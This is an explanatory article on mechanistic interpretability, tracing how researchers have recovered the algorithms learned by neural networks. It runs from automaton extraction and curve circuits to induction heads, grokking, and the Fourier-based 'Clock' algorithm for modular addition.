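# Recovering the algorithms that neural networks learn, and what they reveal about learning

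## What it means to recover an algorithm from a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers choose the network's general structure, data and training method, but training determines the procedure it follows, so a network can do a task well without its builders having a description of how. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's working assumption that the numbers produced by training implement "neural algorithms", with different parts of the network carrying out different steps. Recovering an algorithm means writing down those steps in terms a person can follow. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) sets the ambitious goal of a complete specification of the computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, the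 informal notation programmers use to sketch a program.

### Networks, training and a small task

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sums. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Each resulting number is the output of one neuron. After training, the weights are fixed, while the activations, which are the numbers computed inside the network, vary with the input.

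Training starts from random weights. A program runs the network on examples with known answers and computes a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. It then works out which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Researchers train the network on some of the examples, the training data, and hold back the rest as test data. The network's score on the test data shows whether it generalises, meaning whether what it learned holds beyond the training examples. Many training recipes add weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if its size helps keep the loss low.

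This research centres on modular addition, in which sums wrap round at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock. With p = 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37, because 150 exceeds 113 by 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small networks on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested them on the rest. The networks answered the training pairs perfectly long before they could answer the test pairs, a delay researchers call grokking.

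Their network was a transformer, the design behind modern language models, with a single layer. Its input is a sequence of three symbols, or tokens: the first number, the second number and an equals sign. An embedding turns each token into a list of 128 numbers. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each position to which later parts of the network add their results. Attention then moves information between positions. Each of the four attention heads computes how much the equals sign should take from each position, then copies a mixture in those proportions to the equals sign. Next, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of 512 neurons, processes each position separately. Finally, a set of weights called the unembedding turns the numbers at the equals sign into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the highest score is the network's answer.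 The network has a little over 200,000 weights in total.

At any layer of a transformer, the residual stream equals the embedding plus the sum of everything that the attention and MLP blocks have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers can therefore separate this sum into its terms and examine what each block contributed.

### What a system computes, and how

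The vocabulary for separating a task from a method comes from the study of vision. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio (1976) argued that a nervous system needs to be described at four nearly independent levels: the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms and the hardware. Marr (1976) made the same case in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, using the example of the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. One mathematical theory defines the transform, but several algorithms can compute it, including a serial one suited to digital memory and adders and a parallel one that uses a laser and photographic plates.

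Interpretability researchers have adopted Marr's later version, from 1982, which has three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) phrases them as questions. The computational question is what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic question is which representations and processes the system uses to solve it, and the implementation question is how weights and units realise those processes. For the network above, the computational answer is simply the remainder of a + b after division by 113. The remaining work is to find the steps by which the network gets that remainder and to show which weights carry them out.

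One can easily fill in these levels without learning anything. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that before any interpretation, one can only call the embedding vectors "the representations" and the network's whole run from input to output "the algorithm". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats a complete record of that run as a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input, but as a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A recovered algorithm has to be much shorter than the network and have meaningful steps.

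It is harder to decide how much detail the description of an algorithm should include. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two textbook versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger; the other takes the remainder in a single step and leaves open how to compute it. Every program that carries out the subtracting version also carries out the remainder version, but not the reverse, since a program may find remainders in some other way. The two versions are therefore different but compatible. Two researchers can likewise give different descriptions of one network and both be right, and two networks that match under a coarse description may differ under a more detailed one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes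 much of the confusion over whether all networks learn the same thing to comparisons that mix levels of detail.

Watching outputs cannot settle the algorithm, and two programs for addition modulo 113 show why. One stores a table of all 12,769 answers and looks up the right entry. The other adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. They agree on every possible input, so even an exhaustive test leaves open which of them is running. Inside they have almost nothing in common, and they differ greatly in size. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes the comparison for multiplication: a table for numbers below 100 takes about 70,000 bits, whereas the schoolbook method, with its small table for single digits and its rules for carrying, takes about 800 and works for numbers of any length. (The larger figure allows seven bits per entry. Products as high as 9,801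 need fourteen, so the true gap is wider.)

A network's behaviour gives some evidence about its algorithm. A network that had only stored its training pairs would fail on the test pairs, so a high test score rules out a lookup table of the training pairs, but it doesn't show which correct method of calculation the network uses. Mistakes can be more informative. Ku and colleagues cite experiments in which the language model GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29. A procedure that counted the letters would be unlikely to produce such a large gap, which probably arises because 30 appears more often than 29 in written text. This kind of evidence isn't available for a network that makes no mistakes.

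*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit as a theorem. For any claim about a network's mechanism, D\* is the information that each trial of the best available experiment gives for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. An experimenter who accepts a probability α of wrongly asserting the claim, and who wants to be sure of establishing it when it is true, needs at least log(1/α)/D\* trials on average. If D\* is zero, no number of trials is enough. The paper constructs such a case from a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, and a chain in which signals only travel forwards. The two have identical relations between input and output at a fixed delay, so D\* is zero for experiments on inputs and outputs at that delay. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to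 1 in about 17 trials.

Ordinary training also produces such differences. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other random elements of training. For the same task, the smallest set of attention heads they found that carried the answer had one head in one run and five in another. The two models were 99% and 97% accurate.

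### Features, circuits and interventions

Researchers who look inside a network must choose which units to study. Many single neurons respond to several unrelated things; Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers therefore speak of features, which are properties of the input that a network represents in its activations, often as a pattern across many neurons. They do not agree on a stricter definition. Barez and colleagues require that a feature correspond to some concept, and that changing the feature change the behaviour associated with that concept. Bereska and Gavves prefer to define features as the units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent ones, whether or not a person would recognise them. The difference matters because an investigator who looks only for recognisable concepts may miss part of what the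 network does.

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one computation. The parts may be attention heads, MLP blocks or features, and each connection carries information from one part to another.

Two operations test whether a proposed circuit does what its discoverers believe. Ablation removes or neutralises a part, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs, and the investigator sees what stops working. Activation patching replaces activations from one input with those from another. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". One runs the model on the Italian prompt, saves the activations of some part, inserts them into a run on the French prompt, and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. The size of the effect is the difference

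M(normal run) − M(run with the part replaced),

where M is a score such as the logit for Paris minus the logit for Rome. Patching of this kind picks out the parts that carry the difference between the two prompts. It gives no information about what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer must be a city.

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when all activations outside the circuit are replaced with those from another input. In practice, small circuits seldom pass both tests. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit usually explains 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

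### Standards of success

Claims to have recovered an algorithm rest on evidence that varies widely in strength. The least demanding standard is fit, which means that the weights and activations show the patterns the proposed algorithm would produce. Nanda and colleagues first found periodic patterns throughout their network that were unlikely to arise by chance. Fit alone can mislead, because a network may contain a pattern it does not use. Their network's embedding contained six strong frequencies, but its later parts made significant use of only five.

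A stricter test is to change the parts of the network that the proposed algorithm relies on and check whether the network's behaviour changes as the algorithm implies. When Nanda and colleagues removed the frequencies that their algorithm needs, performance fell to chance, whereas removing the other 95% improved it slightly. Such results are much better evidence than a resemblance, but interventions can fail in their own ways and have supported some explanations that later proved false.

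Prediction is the most demanding standard. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. The strongest form of prediction is a mathematical proof that the network attains a certain accuracy. But a modular addition network has only 12,769 possible input pairs, so anyone can prove its accuracy by running it on all of them, without knowing how it works. A proof is therefore evidence of understanding only if knowledge of the mechanism makes it shorter than this exhaustive check. Few accounts support such a proof, and one that leaves a fifth of the behaviour unexplained may hold up under ablation yet give no useful guarantee of the network's accuracy.

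### One network, or networks in general

Researchers recover algorithms for two reasons, and evidence that is useful for one may be of little use for the other. Some want to know what a particular network does. A company about to deploy a model has reason to care whether its good test results come from a sound method or from a shortcut that will fail in new conditions. Barez and colleagues add that a network that plays chess or Go may have found solutions its developers did not anticipate, and that people could learn these solutions from it.

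The other aim is to learn something true of neural networks in general. Sharkey and colleagues compare small, much-studied networks to the fruit flies and mice that biologists examine closely in the hope that the findings carry over to other species. They also warn that work on toy models may encourage methods that fail in realistic settings. This worry is reasonable because modular addition is unusually convenient to study. Its inputs can all be listed, each input has one exact answer, and the mathematical theory was complete long before anyone trained a network on the task. Large language models work on open-ended text, which has none of these features.

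Even a perfect account of one small network is a single observation. Another training run may produce a different circuit, as happened in the ten runs that He and colleagues examined. A description of the finished weights also doesn't explain why training produced that algorithm rather than another that gives the same answers. To make a general claim, researchers need to find the same result across many seeds, sizes and tasks, or argue from the training process itself that the result had to occur.

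## First extractions, 1991 to 2022: automata, image circuits and induction heads

In the early 1990s, researchers were extracting complete procedures from networks trained to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s obeys a rule, a task where they could check the result exactly. Suppose the rule is that the string never contains three 0s in a row. A machine with four states can check this by reading one symbol at a time and moving to the next state after each symbol. Three of the states record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth records that the rule has been broken. The machine accepts the string if it finishes in any of the first three states. Computer scientists call this kind of machine a deterministic finite automaton, and they call the sets of strings that such machines can recognise regular languages.

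### Automata from recurrent networks

Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks on strings labelled as obeying or breaking a rule. A recurrent network also reads one symbol at a time, and its hidden neurons carry numbers between 0 and 1 from each step to the next. The new value of neuron i is

S_i(t+1) = g( Σ_jk W_ijk S_j(t) I_k(t) ),

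where S_j(t) is the present value of neuron j, I_k(t) is 1 if the current symbol is k and 0 otherwise, the W_ijk are the weights, and g squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Each weight multiplies a hidden value by an input value. The formula therefore resembles an automaton's rule, in which the current state and the current symbol together fix the next state.

In trained networks the hidden values tended to cluster, though they could fall anywhere in their range, and the researchers supposed that each cluster stood for one state of a machine. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, set out the procedure in detail. They divide the range of each of the N neurons into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden values into q^N cells. Starting from the network's initial values, they feed in each symbol, see which cell the hidden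 values land in, and draw an arrow to that cell. Each newly reached cell becomes a state, and they try every symbol from there too. The search ends when every state has an arrow for every symbol, and a standard algorithm then merges redundant states. In their worked example, with two neurons and q = 3, the search visited six of the nine cells, and the resulting machine accepted exactly the strings without three 0s in a row.

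Giles and colleagues also tried the method on a rule they didn't know. A program generated a ten-state automaton at random and used it to label 1,000 strings, and three of the four networks trained on these strings learned to classify them all correctly. The researchers picked the small automaton that their extractions produced most often, then compared it with the program's and found that the two matched. The networks misclassified a few of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually less than 1%, whereas the extracted automaton is correct on strings of any length.

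Omlin and Giles measured this gap with 25 networks trained on 1,000 strings. On test strings of 1,000 symbols, the networks were wrong 4.59% of the time on average. The smallest extracted machines that agreed with the training data were wrong 0.02% of the time.

That helps anyone who wants to learn the rule, but it makes the automaton a less accurate description of the network. The automaton and the network give different answers on long strings, so the network can't be running exactly that automaton. In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), Omlin and Giles attribute such errors to unstable internal states. The automaton is an idealised version of the network without this instability.

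The extracted machine also depends on q. Omlin and Giles extracted three different machines from one network, using q = 3, 6 and 8. All three classified the training strings correctly, but they classified some other strings differently. Omlin and Giles preferred the smallest because small machines generally matched the original rule best, though this does not test how well a machine matches the network. Blair and Pollack pointed out in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (1995) that these networks can also learn non-regular languages, which no finite automaton can recognise. Even then, extraction produces a finite machine, because it divides the hidden values into a finite number of cells.

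Giles and colleagues also extracted machines during training. For the rule about three 0s, the number of states began small, rose, and then settled at four as the network learned. This is an early record of an algorithm taking shape in a network. Watrous and Kuhn demonstrated a separate extraction method in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks* (1991), and Giles's group followed with a journal paper, *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992). Barez and colleagues count this work as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, although it predates the term.

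### "Zoom In" and the curve circuit

Automaton extraction follows a network's states and leaves its weights unexamined. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, read the weights directly, and did so for small parts of a much larger network. They studied InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories, and proposed three claims about neural networks in general:

- Features are the fundamental units of a network. Each corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer.
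- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. This is the claim of universality.

Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and compared them with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, about how cells form, was wrong.

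Their main example is a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each tuned to a different orientation. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. A 5 × 5 grid connects each of these neurons to each of the simpler curve detectors in the layer before. When the simpler detector has a similar orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later neuron responds when the simpler detectors detect pieces of curve all along that arc. When the simpler detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve that bends the opposite way suppresses the response. The pattern of weights rotates with the neuron's orientation, so anyone who understands one neuron in the family largely understands the rest.

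In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues traced the computation back towards the image. The earliest layers contain Gabor filters, which respond to edges at particular angles. Later layers combine these into lines, then early curves, and finally the full curve detectors. To test this account, the researchers wrote a curve-detecting network by hand. Rohin Shah reports in the Alignment Newsletter that one of them set the weights of this network, which had around 50,000 parameters, without looking at the original. The hand-written neurons responded much as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations, though Shah notes that they handled colour and texture less well. Reconstruction is a demanding test because a network built from a description that lacked an essential step would not work. The weakness with colour and texture fits with what *Zoom In* acknowledges,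 that the circuit has many smaller weights whose roles were not understood.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues also tested whether the neurons really detect curves. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that neuron's average activation. The researchers attribute much of the remainder to noisy images and to faint curves that the labelling missed. Drawings of curves could raise the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average, but the detector was fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

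The ten neurons in the family also left gaps in the range of orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors in those gaps. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a layer's activations using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The result supports the idea that features are directions and need not be single neurons. Olah and colleagues had already found that InceptionV1 spreads a car feature across neurons that mainly detect dogs, which they called superposition.

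There was much less evidence for universality. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in four well-known image networks and called this evidence "anecdotal". Stricter tests came later, on small networks trained on the mathematics of groups.

### How an induction head works

The most influential early circuit in a language model is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. After a sequence such as A B ... A, it makes B a more likely prediction. On the sequence A B C A it works as follows:

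1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The residual stream at B now also records that A came before, and the one at C records that B came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a list of numbers called a query at the final A, and another called a key at each earlier position. It attends most to the position whose key best matches the query. Training has set the weights so that a query from A matches a key recording that A came before, which is the key at B.
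3. The induction head copies the identity of B to the final position, which raises the logit for B.

An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers for this, because the position of B holds no information about A until an earlier head copies it there. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred together in training, so it is more than a table of common sequences.

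Researchers first worked out this mechanism in two-layer models with attention but no MLP blocks. Large models are much harder to analyse this way, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the attended token's logit. This definition let them search for induction heads in models of any size, but meeting it does not prove that a head in a large model works by the three steps above.

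### A change in the middle of training

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting tokens better as the preceding text gets longer. They measured it as the difference between the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. They followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times.

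In models with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (natural-log units) and then stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats means giving the correct token about one and a half times as much probability. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss curve had a bump, where the loss briefly fell more steeply than before or after. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

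The models' predictions changed as the mechanism implies. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing the name "Dursleys" when it recurred. They became worse at predicting "Potter" when "Mrs Potter" first appeared, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

These observations are only correlations. For the large models, Olsson and colleagues had as few as 15 snapshots of training, so changes that happened at different times could seem simultaneous. They also note that the changes could have a common cause. Models might learn at this point to combine the work of different layers, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that improve in-context learning.

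Changing the architecture gave stronger evidence. Olsson and colleagues replaced the key at each position j with a mixture of that position's key and the previous one,

k_j → σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1),

where training sets a separate α for each head and σ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. The key at B can now carry information about A without any help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. Ablation gave the most direct evidence. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads destroyed almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they graded their overall case accordingly:

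| Models | Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Induction heads contribute most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLP blocks | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

Although the evidence was weaker for large models, induction heads were an early case in which a recovered mechanism led to a claim about learning. The need for two layers explained why one-layer models showed no bump, and the researchers used it to work out how to change a network so that in-context learning would appear sooner.

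### Why induction heads form suddenly

Later work examined this abruptness on simpler tasks. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports experiments on transformers that had to label an item using labelled examples in the context. The network first learned to guess between the two labels in the context instead of among all five possible labels. Then the loss fell suddenly as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. At the end of training, cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Earlier in training, those heads had helped lower the loss through that path, so the network had partly relied on another method, which the induction heads replaced.

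Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived the sequence of events mathematically. Their network sees N pairs, each an item followed by its label, and then one of the items again, and it must give the matching label. It has two attention layers with one head each. They prove that if all weights start at zero, each training step averages over all possible data, and the data have no preferred directions, then the weights can vary in only 19 independent ways, however large the network is. In their experiments just three of these became large:

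- α makes each label attend to the item before it, as a previous-token head does.
- β makes the final item attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item.
- γ passes the retrieved label to the output.

When they held the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed in much the same way and slightly sooner.

Muşat and colleagues then prove that γ always grows first, β next and α last, the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them. At the start, attention is spread evenly, so the second layer returns an average of everything in the context, and the correct label's share of that average is proportional to 1/N. Passing the average to the output therefore improves the answer slightly, and γ grows at a rate proportional to 1/N. Once γ is in place, attending to the right label improves the answer. But the first layer is still untrained, so each label carries little information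 about its item, and β grows at a rate proportional to 1/N². Once both γ and β are large, better attention in the first layer improves the answer a great deal, and α rises quickly.

This explains why a long period of slow progress ends in a jump. Each part of the circuit does little without the others, so training strengthens it only weakly until the others have formed. The total time for the induction head to form grows as N², so doubling a long context makes it about four times as long. Muşat and colleagues confirmed this scaling in simulations.

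According to Muşat and colleagues, Reddy (2023) had already described induction heads with three corresponding parameters, but had not shown how gradient descent produces them in a network's weights. Other earlier proofs relied on training the network in stages. The new proof lets all three parameters change together, though its timing result assumes that the rest of the network is fixed and that the inputs are perfectly distinct from one another. It doesn't predict when the bump will appear in a language model trained on ordinary text.

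The pattern of repetition in the training data may affect that timing. In experiments by Chan and colleagues (2022), in-context learning depended on features of natural language such as burstiness, the tendency of items to occur in clusters. Muşat and colleagues suggest that clustering brings related items closer together and so shortens the context the network effectively has to search, but they leave this hypothesis for future work.

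## The modular addition network decoded, 2022 to 2023

In large language models, researchers could study the sudden appearance of induction heads mostly through behaviour and occasional snapshots of training. In January 2022, Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI reported another abrupt change, in networks small enough to take apart. They trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in tables of arithmetic. *Grokking*, their paper, was the first to report grokking, the long delay between fitting the training data and generalising.

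### Generalising long after memorising

Their main example is division modulo 97, in which x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. Since y cannot be zero, the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. Each number was a separate token with no internal structure, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. Power and colleagues compare the task to solving a Sudoku. They also note that a network cannot distinguish multiplication modulo 97, with zero left out, from addition modulo 96, because renaming the symbols turns one table into the other.

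The network answered the training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It barely generalised until about step 100,000, and it took close to 1,000,000 steps to do as well on the test questions. Its test loss got worse between about step 100 and step 100,000, which is normally a reason to stop training. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the team found the effect because one member went on holiday and forgot to stop a run. They called it "grokking", after Robert A. Heinlein's word "grok", which means to understand something so thoroughly that the observer becomes part of it.

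The length of the delay depended on the amount of data. For a table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the entries in the training set, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose closer together. Weight decay helped more than any other change to the training, and more than halved the data needed compared with most alternatives. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks did not generalise within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

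Later experiments showed how grokking depends on the amount of training data and the strength of weight decay. For addition modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues saw grokking when they trained on 30 to 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more, the network generalised at once, and with 10 or 20% it had not generalised after 40,000 passes through the data. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained over a thousand small networks to tell whether the first three digits of a string of 1s and 0s contain an odd number of 1s. Networks with too little weight decay only memorised the training data. Those with more grokked, those with more still generalised without a delay, and those with too much learned nothing.

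Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic tasks and transformers. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and found ways to remove it from the arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that uses no neural network. The role of weight decay is less clear. The OpenAI team's million-step run used none, but Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation, which is a change to training that discourages complicated solutions. The two groups used different networks and settings, and the OpenAI run shows that weight decay is not always required.

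Power and colleagues also saw a hint of how their networks did addition. When they plotted each number's output weights as a point on a plane and drew a line from each number to the one 8 larger, the lines traced a circle. They did not work out what the network did with this circle.

### From a periodic plot to a Fourier transform

Nanda and colleagues set out to answer that question by training a small network that showed the puzzling phenomenon and reverse-engineering it exhaustively, an approach Nanda described on the podcast AXRP (2023). Their transformer had one layer, while the OpenAI team's had two, and they left out layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations in most transformers. They trained it with five random seeds on about 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs, using all of them at every step, for 40,000 steps with a weight decay of 1. All five networks had memorised the training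 pairs by about step 1,400, but test accuracy approached 100% only after around 10,000 steps. The researchers analysed one run in detail and then checked the other four.

Tom Lieberum, one of the authors, found the first clue when he saw in plots that the network's internals were periodic. Colouring each square of a 113 × 113 grid by a neuron's activation for the inputs a and b produces a pattern that repeats at regular intervals. In a 2024 talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda summed up the reaction to such plots as "let's apply a Fourier transform and see what happens".

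The Fourier transform describes a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Take one of the 128 numbers in the embedding and write down its value for every token from 0 to 112. This gives a list f(0), f(1), ..., f(112). A wave of frequency k is the list cos(2πkn/p), or the same with a sine, and it completes k cycles as n runs from 0 to p. When p is odd, any list of p numbers equals exactly one sum of the form

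f(n) = A_0 + Σ_k [ A_k cos(2πkn/p) + B_k sin(2πkn/p) ],

where k runs from 1 to (p − 1)/2. Higher frequencies add nothing new, because at whole numbers a cosine of frequency p − k is identical to one of frequency k. For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies.

A_k equals 2/p times the sum of f(n) cos(2πkn/p) over all n. This isolates one wave because the product of any two different waves that make up f adds up to zero over all n. Replacing the cosine with a sine gives B_k.

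The transform turns p numbers into p coefficients that describe the same list in a different way. It is informative when most of the coefficients are close to zero. A list that follows a single wave has at most two large coefficients, while a list of random numbers has coefficients of broadly similar size at every frequency. A spike, a list with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, contains every frequency in equal amounts.

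The pair cos(wn) and sin(wn), with w = 2πk/p, is a Fourier feature of the number n. It places n on a circle at the angle wn. Adding 1 to n moves the point round by the angle w, and after p such moves the point has gone round k times and is back where it began. Numbers that differ by p therefore share a position, which gives the wrapping that defines modular addition. Neighbours on the circle need not be consecutive numbers. With p = 113 and k = 14, for example, adding 8 to a number moves its point 112/113 of a turn, which leaves it right beside its starting place. A circle like this would explain why steps of 8 brought out the pattern in the OpenAI team's plot.

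When Nanda and colleagues applied the transform to the trained embedding, only six of the 56 frequencies had non-negligible coefficients. The embedding did not have this pattern before training. The transform of the logits was similarly sparse. Each logit depends on both a and b, so its values fill a 113 × 113 table, and a two-dimensional version of the transform expresses the table as a sum of products such as cos(wa) sin(w′b). Of the 12,769 possible components, only 20 were large. At each of five frequencies w, these were the four products of cos(wa) or sin(wa) with cos(wb) or sin(wb), so a and b always had the same frequency.

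Products of this kind appear in the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum, which suggests a way to add. In his slides, *Mechanistic Interpretability & Mathematics*, Nanda next observes that each logit is close to a sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)), where c is the candidate answer. Each term is largest when its angle is zero, which happens when c is the right answer.

### The algorithm

Nanda and colleagues call the resulting procedure Fourier multiplication; later researchers call it the Clock, to distinguish it from a rival. For each of a few frequencies w = 2πk/p, it has three steps:

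1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Attention and the MLP multiply these numbers in pairs and combine the products to get
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
3. For every candidate c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc),
   and add the results for all the frequencies. The total is the logit for c.

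On the circle, this amounts to rotating a point by the angle for a, then by the angle for b, then back by the angle for c. The point returns to its start only if c equals a + b modulo p.

The first and last steps are easy for a network. The embedding is a lookup table with an entry for every number, so training can store any function of a in it, including a cosine. In the last step, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each candidate c, so they can be weights. The second step is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and a layer of weights can only multiply its inputs by fixed numbers and add the results.

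A small case shows the arithmetic. Let p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, so that the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2. At frequency k = 1, w is 2π/7, and the embedding gives −0.90 and 0.43 for the cosine and sine of 3w, and 0.62 and −0.78 for those of 6w. The second step then gives

cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22,
sin(w(a + b)) = (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97.

These are the cosine and sine of 2w, so the point is at the position for 2, although no step subtracted 7. For the candidate c = 2, the third step squares the two numbers and adds them, which gives 1, as it does for the cosine and sine of any angle. For c = 3, whose cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43, the third step gives (−0.22)(−0.90) + (0.97)(0.43) = 0.62.

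The other two frequencies work the same way with w = 4π/7 and w = 6π/7. The scores for all seven candidates are:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

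Each frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but only 1 against 0.62 for the next best. When the scores from all three frequencies are added, the right answer gets 3 and every wrong answer gets −0.5, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at the others. Apart from a constant, the totals are zero everywhere except at c = 2.

### Why five frequencies are enough for 113

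With p = 113, a single frequency would rank the right answer first, but the closest wrong answers would score 0.9985 to its 1, whichever frequency the network used. A network exponentiates logits to get probabilities, so a lead of 0.0015 would make the right answer barely more probable than those wrong answers. Multiplying all the logits by thousands would fix this, but that requires large weights, which weight decay penalizes. Pearce and colleagues give the same explanation for why their addition networks use several frequencies.

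A wrong answer that differs from the right one by d scores cos(2πkd/p) at frequency k, which is close to 1 only if kd is close to a multiple of p. With p = 113, an answer that is off by d = 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14, because 14 × 8 = 112. The same answer scores −0.990 at k = 35, so adding that frequency rules it out. An answer that is off by d = 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.96), but −0.65 at k = 52. To compete with the right answer, a wrong answer would have to score close to 1 at every frequency, and each added frequency makes this less likely.

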